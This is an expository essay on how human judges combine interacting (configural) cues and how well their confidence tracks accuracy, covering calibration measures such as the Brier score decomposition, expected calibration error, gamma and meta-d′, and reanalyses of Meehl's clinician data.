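# How human judges' confidence tracks accuracy when verdicts depend on interacting cues

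## Cues that interact, and confidence in a verdict

Confidence is a person's own estimate of the chance that a verdict is right, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that prove right. The two often agree, but a doctor can be sure of a wrong diagnosis or doubt a correct one. Since the 1950s psychologists have studied how people combine several pieces of information into one verdict, and how closely confidence follows accuracy. Both questions apply to tasks with interacting cues, where the meaning of one piece of information depends on the others. A judge who misses such a dependence may make mistakes, but few experiments have directly tested whether the judge's confidence drops accordingly.

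### Cue, criterion, verdict

A cue is a feature of the case that the judge can observe and use, such as a symptom or a test score. The criterion is the true state or quality that the verdict is meant to match, such as the patient's actual illness. The verdict is the judge's answer. The Brunswik Society (2022) describes the usual laboratory task, in which a participant sees a set of cues, predicts the criterion, often learns the right answer, and then moves to the next case. Some cues are more relevant to the criterion than others, and the participant has to find out which.

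The simplest way to combine cues is an additive rule, which gives each cue a fixed weight and sums. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wrote such a rule for clinicians as

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

where J is the judgment, each X is the value of one cue and each A is its weight. The weights may be very unequal, and some may be negative. But they stay the same from case to case: under this rule a fever adds as much to the suspicion of flu in a patient with a cough as in a patient without one.

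Cues interact when one of them changes the strength, relevance or direction of another. Psychologists call such cues configural. Hoffman's formula for them includes products such as X₁X₂, so how a judge interprets one cue can depend on another.

Empty tables in a restaurant, for example, are a bad sign at eight on a Saturday evening but mean nothing at four on a Monday afternoon. Similarly, a citation in an AI model's answer counts in the answer's favour if the source supports the claim, and against it if the source does not. A grader who gives a fixed bonus for every citation, without opening the sources, applies an additive rule to cues that interact.

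### Two kinds of flu

Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, explain the idea with a doctor who must decide which of two equally common types of flu a patient has. The doctor has two cues, each with two equally frequent values, and the value of one does not help predict the value of the other.

Cue 1 points to the right flu 90% of the time when cue 2 has its first value, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when cue 2 has its second value. A doctor who ignores cue 2 finds cue 1 right in 70% of cases, the average of the two. Cue 2 shows the doctor whether cue 1 is informative, but it doesn't help identify the flu by itself, because each of its values occurs equally often with each flu.

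Edgell and colleagues compare this to an interaction in the analysis of variance, a statistical method that splits differences between averages into the separate effect of each factor and the effect of their combination. With their numbers the split comes out neatly:

probability of flu 1 = 0.5 ± 0.2 (cue 1) ± 0 (cue 2) ± 0.2 (the pairing)

The cue 1 term is positive when cue 1 has its first value. The pairing term is positive when both cues have their first value or both have their second, and negative otherwise. If both cues have their first value, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. If cue 2 switches to its second value, the pairing term becomes negative and the sum falls to 0.5. An additive rule has no pairing term, so the best it can do in this example is give 0.7 for the first value of cue 1 and 0.3 for the second, whatever the value of cue 2.

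One cue can strengthen or weaken another, make it irrelevant, or reverse its meaning. In the flu example, one cue makes another irrelevant. The other rows below use made-up numbers for comparison.

| How cue 2 affects cue 1 | Cue 1 right when cue 2 has its first value | Cue 1 right when cue 2 has its second value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Changes its strength | 90% | 70% | 80% |
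| Makes it irrelevant (the flu example) | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Reverses it | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Exclusive-or rule | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The exclusive-or rule is the extreme case, in which two cues together determine the answer but neither alone carries any information. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) gives an example in which black squares and white triangles belong to one category, and white squares and black triangles to the other. Someone who knows only the colour or only the shape has to guess. In the flu formula, both single-cue terms would be zero and the pairing term would rise to 0.5.

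No weighted sum can reproduce a rule that makes the right answer yes only when exactly one of two cues is present. Suppose the cues have weights a and b, and the verdict is yes when the weights of the cues present add up to more than c. Each cue alone must produce a yes, so a and b must each exceed c. The absence of both must produce a no, so c cannot be below zero. But then a + b also exceeds c, so the verdict is yes when both cues are present, where the right answer is no. A weighted sum can therefore get at most three of the four cue combinations right.

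Cues can interact in the world, in the judge's way of judging, or in both. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two stockbrokers to rate 128 hypothetical companies. One broker treated rising trading volume as a good sign when the share price was rising and as a bad sign when it was falling, explaining that a price which falls on heavy volume means everyone is selling. The broker's rule therefore reverses the meaning of volume, but the companies had no later share prices, so the ratings cannot show whether that meaning also reverses in the market.

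### Conjunctive and disjunctive rules

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, defines two kinds of configural rule. Under a conjunctive rule, the judgment depends mainly on the cues with low values, and under a disjunctive rule, it depends mainly on the cues with high values. A high value is one that pushes the judgment up, so a high score can be unfavorable.

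In Ganzach's example, two mental patients have the same average on two equally important tests. One has two moderate scores, and the other has one score that indicates severe illness and one low score. An additive rule rates the two about equally ill. A disjunctive rule rates the patient with the uneven scores as more ill, because the high score dominates, while a conjunctive rule rates that patient as less ill. A strict conjunctive rule requires a case to pass on every cue. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, describes a well-known model of this type as a strategy of multiple cut-offs.

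A conjunctive rule, which gives a yes only when two symptoms are both present, is harder to tell from addition than the exclusive-or rule is. A judge can reach the same verdicts by giving each symptom one point and requiring two, so an observer who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which method the judge used. Of the sixteen possible yes-or-no rules on two yes-or-no cues, only exclusive-or and its opposite (yes when both cues are present or both are absent) cannot be reproduced by a weighted sum with a cut-off.

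### Four things that resemble interaction

A task can have many cues without any interaction between them. Slovic's two brokers considered eleven factors, which form 55 possible pairs, yet the factors individually accounted for about 72% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 80% in the other's. Combinations of factors accounted for 7% and 5%. Slovic thought these percentages understated the role of combinations, and another index put their share at 27% and 19%, but by either measure the factors' effects on the ratings were mostly additive.

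Correlation between cues is different from interaction between them. Hoffman discusses a case in which one cue correlates 0.40 with the criterion, a second cue does not correlate with it at all, and the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. The best additive formula gives the second cue a negative weight, which raises the correlation between prediction and criterion from 0.40 to 0.57. Subtracting the second cue helps because it removes variation in the first cue that is unrelated to the criterion. As in the flu example, a cue that is useless alone becomes useful alongside another, but here both weights are fixed and the cues do not interact. In the flu example, the cues interact but do not correlate.

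Cues may also disagree. Ganzach mentions social workers who must decide how far to intervene for a child whose father's attitude is adequate and whose mother's is poor. Under an additive rule, the two cues partly cancel. They interact only if the mother's poor attitude changes how much weight the social worker gives the father's. In an earlier study, Ganzach found that expert social workers did shift weight towards the more positive cue.

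A curved relation between a single cue and the judgment is the hardest case to distinguish from an interaction between cues. Hoffman suspected that clinicians often treat extreme scores as decisive and pay little attention to the middle of the scale. Suppose one patient scores 5 and 5 on two tests and another scores 9 and 1. The sums are equal, but if the judge's sense of severity grows with the square of the score, the totals become 50 and 82. The patient with uneven scores then looks more ill, as under a disjunctive rule, even though each score contributes independently of the other. Ganzach considered this explanation for the clinicians' judgments but preferred the configural one as more parsimonious, though parsimony is hardly a test of which is correct. Experiments with two-valued cues avoid the problem because a straight line fits any two points.

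### Confidence in a verdict

Confidence here means a judge's stated estimate, as a probability or a rating on a scale, of how likely their own verdict is to be right. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, distinguishes confidence from certainty about the world. A doctor can be certain that one type of flu is more common this winter and still have little confidence in a particular diagnosis.

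In a choice between two answers, 50% confidence is a guess. A doctor who understood both cues in the flu example would state 90% confidence in half of the cases and 50% in the other half. The doctor's confidence would be well calibrated (it would match the share of verdicts that were right) and would have some resolution (it would tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones).

*Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes the leading theory, that confidence is the judge's own estimate of the probability that the decision is correct, and reports that tests of it have given mixed results. Even if the theory holds, the accuracy of that estimate depends on the judge's beliefs about the task. Fleming argues that confidence depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, and that either model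 may be wrong. This suggests that confidence can be misplaced when cues interact, because a doctor whose model of the illness leaves out cue 2 has no reason to be less confident when cue 2 takes its second value.

### The argument and where it could fail

From these pieces one can build an argument in four steps.

1. The right verdict depends on combinations of cues. This is a claim about the task, and it is false wherever the cues merely add up. It is also of little consequence where the interaction is too weak to change how often a verdict is right.

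2. Judges mostly weigh cues one by one. Ogilvie notes that additive models approximate people's use of information well in a wide variety of tasks, though Hoffman warned that a formula can predict judgments without matching the mental process behind them. The premise is false if judges give combinations their due weight. Edgell and colleagues point out that students can learn combinations from feedback, if less fully than single cues of equal value.

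3. Judges' confidence does not register the combinations they miss. This is false if a missed combination leaves some trace that the judge notices, such as hesitation or a memory of past errors. There is reason to take that possibility seriously. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reports that most changes to a perceptual task, such as a sharper or noisier image, move confidence and accuracy together, and that exceptions are rare and often moderate in size. Those are mainly tasks of seeing, so they bear on interacting cues only by inference.

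4. Therefore confidence outruns accuracy most where cues interact.

The flu example shows that the conclusion requires more than it seems to. A doctor might ignore cue 2 but know from long experience that cue 1 is right 70% of the time. This doctor loses no accuracy, because cue 1 is the best guide when cue 2 has its first value and nothing helps when cue 2 has its second. The doctor states 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, and so is not overconfident on average. But that confidence is 20 points too low in the half of cases where cue 2 has its first value, and 20 points too high in the other half.

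The doctor will be overconfident on average if cue 1 was more reliable among earlier patients than it is now. Suppose that nine in ten of those earlier patients had cue 2 at its first value. Cue 1 was then right 86% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). Among patients for whom the two values are equally common, the doctor would still state 86% confidence but be right 70% of the time. If cue 2 reversed cue 1, as in the table's fourth row, the doctor would state 84% and be right 60% of the time. If nine in ten earlier patients had instead had cue 2 at its second value, the doctor would have found cue 1 right only 54% of the time, and would now be underconfident. So the third premise leads to overconfidence only if judges base their confidence on cases in which the cue was more reliable than it is now, or if something else raises their confidence.

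Because the conclusion includes the word "most", supporting it also requires a comparison. Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty in many kinds of task, and interactions can make a task harder. To support the conclusion, an experiment therefore has to compare interacting cues with additive cues on which judges are equally accurate.

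## How the match between confidence and accuracy is measured

Researchers use several measures of how well confidence matches accuracy, because confidence can go wrong in more than one way. Some judges are too confident on average. Others have average confidence that matches their overall accuracy, but they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A measure of the first fault can miss the second.

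### Calibration and overconfidence

A judge is calibrated if, at each level of stated confidence, the percentage of verdicts that are correct equals that level. A single wrong verdict at 70% confidence is not evidence of poor calibration. But *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that something is wrong if a judge gives 70% to 10,000 statements and only 25 of them are true. To check calibration, a researcher groups the verdicts by stated confidence, calculates the percentage correct in each group and plots it against stated confidence.

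Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the proportion of verdicts that are right. *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) uses this definition. A negative value means underconfidence. Because the measure is a difference between two averages, too much confidence in some verdicts cancels too little in others, as happens with the doctor who ignores cue 2.

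The difference can also shrink from either side. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment in which Oskamp asked people to decide, from 200 personality-test profiles, whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Students who learned some simple scoring rules raised their accuracy from 67% to 73%, while their mean confidence stayed at 78%. Students who instead saw their own calibration curves lowered their confidence from 78% to 74%, and their accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups became less overconfident, but only one became better at the task. (The experiment did not vary whether the test scores interacted.)

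Researchers can measure overconfidence by comparing a single estimate from each person with their actual score. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, gives the example of someone who correctly believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right. That estimate doesn't show whether the person knew which pairs they got wrong. Measuring that requires a confidence judgment on every item.

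### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − c)²

Here p is the stated probability that the verdict is right, and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

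Judges get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting their true confidence. A judge who believes a verdict has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so. Saying 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score to stop weather forecasters from misreporting their confidence to improve their scores.

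Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2. In one of his examples, it rains on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every time scores 0.42, twice the 0.21 above. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check which version the researchers used.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

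Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

To compute them, group the verdicts by stated probability. Let a be the share of all verdicts that are right, and aₚ the share right among verdicts given probability p. Then, averaging over all verdicts,

calibration error = average of (p − aₚ)²

resolution = average of (aₚ − a)²

outcome variance = a(1 − a)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the derivation in two steps. Within a group the stated probability is fixed, so the mean squared gap between it and the outcomes is (p − aₚ)² plus the variance of those outcomes, aₚ(1 − aₚ). Averaged over groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is the variance within groups, which equals the total variance, a(1 − a), minus the variance between groups, called the resolution.

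Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that outcome variance is the score of a constant judge, who always states the overall share of verdicts that are right. According to *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the calibration error is how much a judge's score improves when each stated probability is replaced with the share of verdicts that proved right at that level, and the resolution is how much better the corrected judge scores than the constant one.

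Resolution cannot exceed the variance of the outcomes, so it can reach its maximum of 0.25 only when half the verdicts are right. Baranski and Petrusic note that resolution and calibration error are both rarely above 0.10. By that standard, a difference of a few hundredths is substantial.

### Expected calibration error

Research on AI models mostly uses a different summary, expected calibration error, which takes the plain size of each gap instead of its square:

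expected calibration error = average of |p − aₚ|

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces the name to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, though Oskamp scored his participants in much the same way in 1962. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.03 for the United States Weather Bureau's short-range rain forecasts of 1967 and 1968, which they considered excellent.

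Few judges state exactly the same probability often enough to form a group, so researchers usually sort confidence into intervals, or bins, and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the procedure. Binning has three drawbacks.

- Opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a judge is right 68% of the time when saying 62%, and 62% of the time when saying 68%, equally often. With a bin from 60% to 69%, the judge looks perfect.
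- The result depends on the number of bins. When the language model GPT-5.2 gave nearly all its answers confidence values such as 90, 95 and 100, its expected calibration error differed by about 13% between 10 bins and 20, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports. Human judges who favour round numbers would raise the same problem.
- Small samples inflate the error. If a perfectly calibrated judge says 70% ten times, chance alone will put the share right about 11 points away from 70% on average. With a thousand verdicts the figure is about one point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible only when the bins are few relative to the data.

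### Four doctors with the same verdicts

In the flu example, cue 1 is right 90% or 50% of the time, depending on cue 2. Four hypothetical doctors follow cue 1 in every case and differ only in their confidence. Their verdicts are identical and 70% of them are right, so the outcome variance is 0.21 for each doctor.

| Doctor | Confidence at cue 2's first / second value | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
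|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cue 2 | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sees the interaction | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Sees it but overstates | 100% / 60% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Has it backwards | 50% / 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The doctor who ignores cue 2 is perfectly calibrated. Calibration measures sort cases by the judge's stated confidence, and this doctor always stated the same confidence, so the informative and uninformative cases fall into one group. The doctor who sees the interaction splits that group in two, and is right in 90% of the informative cases and 50% of the uninformative ones. Each figure is 20 points from the 70% average, which gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04 and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. Missing an interaction can therefore reduce resolution to zero without changing accuracy or calibration.

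The overstating doctor is the only one of the four who is overconfident, yet scores better than the calibrated doctor who ignores cue 2. Overstatement is also easier to correct than ignoring a cue. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can always restore calibration but cannot improve resolution. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence rating the overstating doctor gives would restore calibration. No correction can turn the other doctor's constant 70% into 90% for some cases and 50% for others, because that doctor's answers don't vary with cue 2.

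Resolution in Murphy's formula depends on how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, regardless of whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. The doctor who has the interaction backwards therefore also has a resolution of 0.04. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that has the highest possible resolution because its probabilities are exactly the reverse of the truth. The reversal appears only in the calibration error.

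All these figures concern the chance that the verdict is right. A researcher could instead ask each doctor for the probability of the first type of flu. The doctor who ignores cue 2 would then answer 70% or 30%, depending on cue 1, and would have a resolution of 0.04 instead of zero. The doctor who sees the interaction would have a resolution of 0.08. The outcome variance would rise to 0.25 because the two types are equally common. The Brier scores would stay at 0.21 and 0.17. A resolution figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the judge answered.

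### A different mix of cases

If cue 2 makes cue 1 useless in 90% of cases instead of half, following cue 1 is right only 54% of the time. A doctor who still reports 70% confidence is overconfident by 16 points and scores 0.27.

The doctor who sees the interaction still says 90% or 50%, remains calibrated and scores 0.23. But this doctor's resolution drops from 0.04 to 0.014, despite understanding the task as well as before, because informative cases are now rare and there is less variation in accuracy for confidence to track. Resolution depends on the mix of cases as well as the judge, so researchers can't directly compare it between experiments with different mixes. Some researchers divide resolution by the outcome variance, but that doesn't solve the problem here, because the ratio also falls, from 0.19 to 0.06.

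Under the exclusive-or rule, a judge who relies on one cue is right half the time, so any confidence above 50% is overconfidence. If that judge always says 70%, they are overconfident by 20 points and have a Brier score of 0.29. A judge who knows the rule and is always certain scores 0. Both have zero resolution, the first because their confidence never varies and the second because they have no wrong verdicts to separate from the right ones. Zero resolution therefore suggests a missed interaction only if the judge makes errors that were predictable from the cues.

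### Rank measures and meta-d′

Rank measures use only the order of a judge's confidence ratings, so the ratings don't have to be probabilities. The most common is gamma, which is based on pairing every right verdict with every wrong one. It equals the number of pairs in which the judge was more confident in the right verdict minus the number in which the judge was more confident in the wrong one, all divided by the number of untied pairs.

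Out of 100 verdicts in the original flu example, the doctor who sees the interaction gets 45 right and 5 wrong at 90% confidence, and 25 right and 25 wrong at 50%. When each right verdict is paired with each wrong one, the right verdict has more confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs and less in 5 × 25 = 125, so gamma is (1,125 − 125) / (1,125 + 125) = 0.8. For the doctor who has the interaction backwards, gamma is −0.8. For the doctor who always says 70%, every pair is a tie and gamma is undefined. Some psychologists call gamma resolution, as in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, although it can differ sharply from Murphy's measure. With the changed mix of cases, gamma stays at 0.8 while Murphy's resolution falls by almost two thirds.

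*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) warns that gamma also shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. It recommends measures from signal detection theory, which models how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. One is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The doctor who always says 70% scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the doctor who sees the interaction scores 0.74.

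An example in the same paper shows how far resolution and calibration can diverge. A woman answers 60% of general knowledge questions correctly, giving 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. She is overconfident by 26 points, yet her confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. Under Murphy's formula, her resolution is already 0.24, the maximum at 60% accuracy, so more diverse ratings would not raise it, although Fleming and Lau say they would. The formula depends on the accuracy at each confidence level, not on the distance between the levels.

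Meta-d′ can be used to adjust for task difficulty. Gamma and the ROC area both depend on how well people do the task itself, so a group that finds interacting cues harder may score lower on them for that reason alone. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person's verdicts distinguish the two possible answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person who used confidence ideally would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because the two are in the same units, the ratio meta-d′/d′ measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal in theory, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the verdicts is lost when the person judges confidence.

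The method assumes roughly constant difficulty, and interacting cues can violate that assumption. All four doctors have a d′ of about 1.05. The doctor who sees the interaction has a meta-d′ of about 2.1, twice the supposed ideal, because cue 2 informs the doctor's confidence without ever changing a verdict. A doctor in such a task could therefore have a ratio of 1 and still miss a good deal of information.

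### Ratings that are not probabilities

Many studies ask for confidence on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. If verdicts rated "extremely" are right more often than verdicts rated "somewhat", the ratings show resolution, but they cannot show calibration because no particular share of right verdicts corresponds to "extremely". Fleming and Lau note that researchers can check a probability of 0.7 against the share of verdicts that prove right, but a rating of 4 has no meaning outside the experiment.

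A 0-to-100 confidence scale can make people look underconfident when their ratings are read as probabilities. Bonder and Gopher (2019), in *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task*, asked people whether a small gap was on the left or right side of a square and had them rate their confidence from 0 (a complete guess) to 100 (absolutely sure). With two possible answers, a complete guess is right half the time, so a participant who spaced the ratings evenly between a guess and certainty would enter 70 for a verdict with an 85% chance of being right. Read as a probability, that rating looks 15 points underconfident. Bonder and Gopher reported underconfidence, and some or all of it may come from the scale.

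A scale from 50% to 100% avoids this but gives people no way to report that they have just made a mistake. Participants in pilot studies told Baranski and Petrusic that they had noticed such mistakes, so the researchers extended the scale down to 0%, meaning certainty of an error. In the first experiment, participants used the lower half of the scale in about a tenth of the trials analysed.

Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a verbal scale can still reveal shifts in calibration between conditions, even though it cannot show whether anyone is calibrated. Rahnev prefers to compare conditions of equal accuracy in any case, because overconfidence in a single condition may reflect only a general habit of giving high ratings. If the same people were equally accurate with interacting and additive cues but gave higher confidence ratings with interacting ones, that habit could not explain the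 difference.

Another solution is to convert ratings into probabilities. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 40% of their items to estimate how often people were right at each rating. They made the estimates using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall, and then applied the curve to the remaining items. This makes one person's confidence comparable with an AI model's, which was their aim. However, the conversion removes any overconfidence, so the converted ratings cannot be used to measure it.

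### Errors in the answer key

Every measure so far requires knowing which verdicts are right. When the answer key contains mistakes, judges look less accurate than they are while their stated confidence stays the same, which makes them look overconfident.

Suppose a grader marks AI answers as correct or incorrect, is right 90% of the time and says 90%. The key is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the grader's mistakes. Grader and key agree when both are right, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and when both are wrong, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The grader therefore appears to be right 82% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated grader looks overconfident by 8 points. For yes-or-no items and an error rate e in the key,

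apparent accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The false overconfidence is largest for the best graders. A grader who is always right and always certain would appear overconfident by 10 points, while a grader who guesses and reports 50% confidence would appear calibrated.

Errors in the answer key also lower measured resolution. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, the doctor who sees the interaction appears to be right 82% of the time instead of 90% in one set of cases, and still 50% in the other. Measured resolution drops from 0.04 to 0.026, so an experimenter would underestimate how much that doctor gains from noticing cue 2.

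Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study how errors in human labels bias measurements of how well computer predictions are calibrated. Adding more items generally doesn't remove the bias. If the error rate is known, the true accuracy can be calculated from the measured accuracy. For example, if there are two possible labels and 10% are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 0.82 implies a true accuracy of (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. If the error rate is unknown, they estimate it from several people's labels for the same items, assuming that those people err independently.

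Majority votes also work best when people's errors are independent. If three people each make independent errors on 10% of cases, their majority key is wrong on 2.8%, and a grader who is right 90% of the time appears right 88% of the time. But a vote does little against mistakes that people share, and an interaction that is easy to miss is likely to cause such mistakes. If everyone who wrote the flu key had relied on cue 1 alone, the doctor who ignores cue 2 would agree with the key in every case and appear to be right 100% of the time. A stated confidence of 70% would then look like underconfidence of 30 points.

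## Whether judges use combinations of cues

The argument's second premise is that judges mostly weigh cues one by one. Many experts would say that they consider cues in combination. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with statistical formulas, made a well-known case for them in a conference address that Ganzach quotes. Meehl predicted that a formula would beat student clinicians but lose to skilled ones. He thought that students nearly add up the scores, but weight them poorly and rate the same patient differently from one day to the next. Skilled clinicians make these errors too, but Meehl thought that they also read the pattern of the scores, and that this helped their accuracy more than the errors hurt it.

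Meehl had in mind the MMPI (Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory), a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of scores on separate scales. In the 1950s he collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been diagnosed with either psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, or neurosis, a milder disorder such as chronic anxiety. Twenty-nine clinicians (13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees) rated every profile from 1 (least psychotic) to 11 (most psychotic). Clinicians commonly believed that telling the two groups apart required reading the scales together, so judges who ever use combinations of cues should use them on this task. Researchers were still reanalysing these ratings in 2000.

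### Inferring the rule from the verdicts

Researchers usually work out a judge's rule from the verdicts, a method called policy capturing. Hoffman required that every patient have values on the same cues, and that each value be a number or an ordered category. The researcher uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judge's ratings. If the judge adds up the cues, the formula should fit almost perfectly, apart from the judge's inconsistency.

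To compare judges, Hoffman turned the regression weights into relative weights that sum to 1:

relative weight of a cue = β × r / R²

Here β is the cue's standardized regression weight, r is its correlation with the ratings, and R² is the share of variance in the ratings that the whole formula explains. A cue that is uncorrelated with the ratings gets a relative weight of zero, even if its regression weight is large.

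A researcher can add products of cues to the regression, but cues in real case files are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer solved this in 1968 by inventing the cases and using analysis of variance. If every combination of cue values occurs equally often, researchers can calculate the effects of each cue and each pair of cues separately. This design requires many cases. Eleven two-valued cues have 2,048 combinations, so Slovic gave the stockbrokers a carefully chosen sixteenth of them. That selection keeps the effects of single cues and pairs separate, assuming that combinations of three or more cues have little effect.

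Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer asked radiologists to judge from a set of X-ray signs whether a stomach ulcer was malignant. According to Slovic's summary, the radiologists used combinations of signs in many cases, but these had only a slight influence overall, and a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Brown and Solomon (1989), in *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, put the share of variance due to interactions at about 10% and call this one of the highest figures in the psychological research.

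### What combinations add to accuracy

A judge may use combinations without becoming more accurate. The lens model, which pictures the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the criterion, can separate the two questions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied its main equation to Meehl's data:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. The other terms come from fitting one additive formula to the criterion and another to the judgments, with both formulas using the same cues.

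- Re is the correlation between the criterion and the formula fitted to it.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the judge's weights resemble the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the criterion and of the judgments that the two formulas leave unexplained.

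The equation follows from splitting each variable into an additive prediction and a remainder. In standardized form, the criterion is Re times its prediction plus √(1 − Re²) times its remainder, and the judgment splits the same way with Rs. In a regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. When the two splits are multiplied out, the products of a prediction and a remainder therefore drop out. The product of the two predictions gives the first term, and the product of the two remainders gives the second.

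Valid use of combinations raises C, because the judge then departs from the additive formula in the same cases as the criterion does. Valid use of a curved relation with a single cue also raises C. Random error in the judgments cannot raise C on average, but it can hide valid use of combinations by adding noise to the part of the judgments that the additive formula doesn't explain.

The average clinician in Meehl's data had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum is 0.29. The actual average accuracy was 0.28, and the small gap arises because the inputs are averages over 29 people. About a sixth of the average clinician's accuracy therefore came from something other than adding up the scales.

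Goldberg then replaced each clinician with the additive formula fitted to that clinician's own ratings. The formula is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1, but it loses whatever accuracy the clinician gained from combinations of cues. Its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. Compared with the typical clinician, the formula gains 0.07 in accuracy from perfect consistency and loses 0.05 from leaving out combinations. If C had been about 0.13 instead of 0.08, with the other values unchanged, the clinician and the formula would have been equally accurate.

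The results were fairly close, but the formula for each clinician was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of 29 cases, and no clinician beat their own formula by more than a trivial margin. The best clinician reached 0.39, while a rule that adds three of the scales and subtracts two others reached 0.44. Meehl's prediction about skilled clinicians therefore failed in his own data. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later compared human judgment with mechanical methods across 136 studies and found that the mechanical methods almost always did as well or better.

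One of Goldberg's results suggests that clinicians do use combinations of cues, even though a formula outperformed them. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, much of the random error cancelled out. Rs rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13, and the averaged ratings were slightly more accurate than the additive formula fitted to them (0.35 against 0.33). The clinicians evidently shared some valid knowledge that a weighted sum left out, although it added little accuracy.

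### Experts and trainees

Goldberg's C shows that the clinicians gained something beyond addition, but not what they were doing. Ganzach tested one possibility, that they gave extra weight to the most pathological scores in a profile. The test added one term to the usual weighted sum:

rating = constant + weighted sum of the 11 scales + b × scatter

Scatter measures how far a patient's standardized scores spread around the patient's own average. A positive b indicates a disjunctive rule, where judges rate uneven profiles as more psychotic, and a negative b indicates a conjunctive rule.

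Both groups followed a disjunctive rule, but the 13 staff psychologists did so more strongly (average b = 0.162) than the 16 trainees (average b = 0.105). Group membership explained 36% of the differences in b between individuals. b differed reliably from zero for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and the other four were trainees. The two groups gave nearly the same weights to the individual scales. Meehl was therefore right that more experienced clinicians make more use of patterns. Ganzach attributes this to training, in which clinical psychologists learn to look for illness more than for health.

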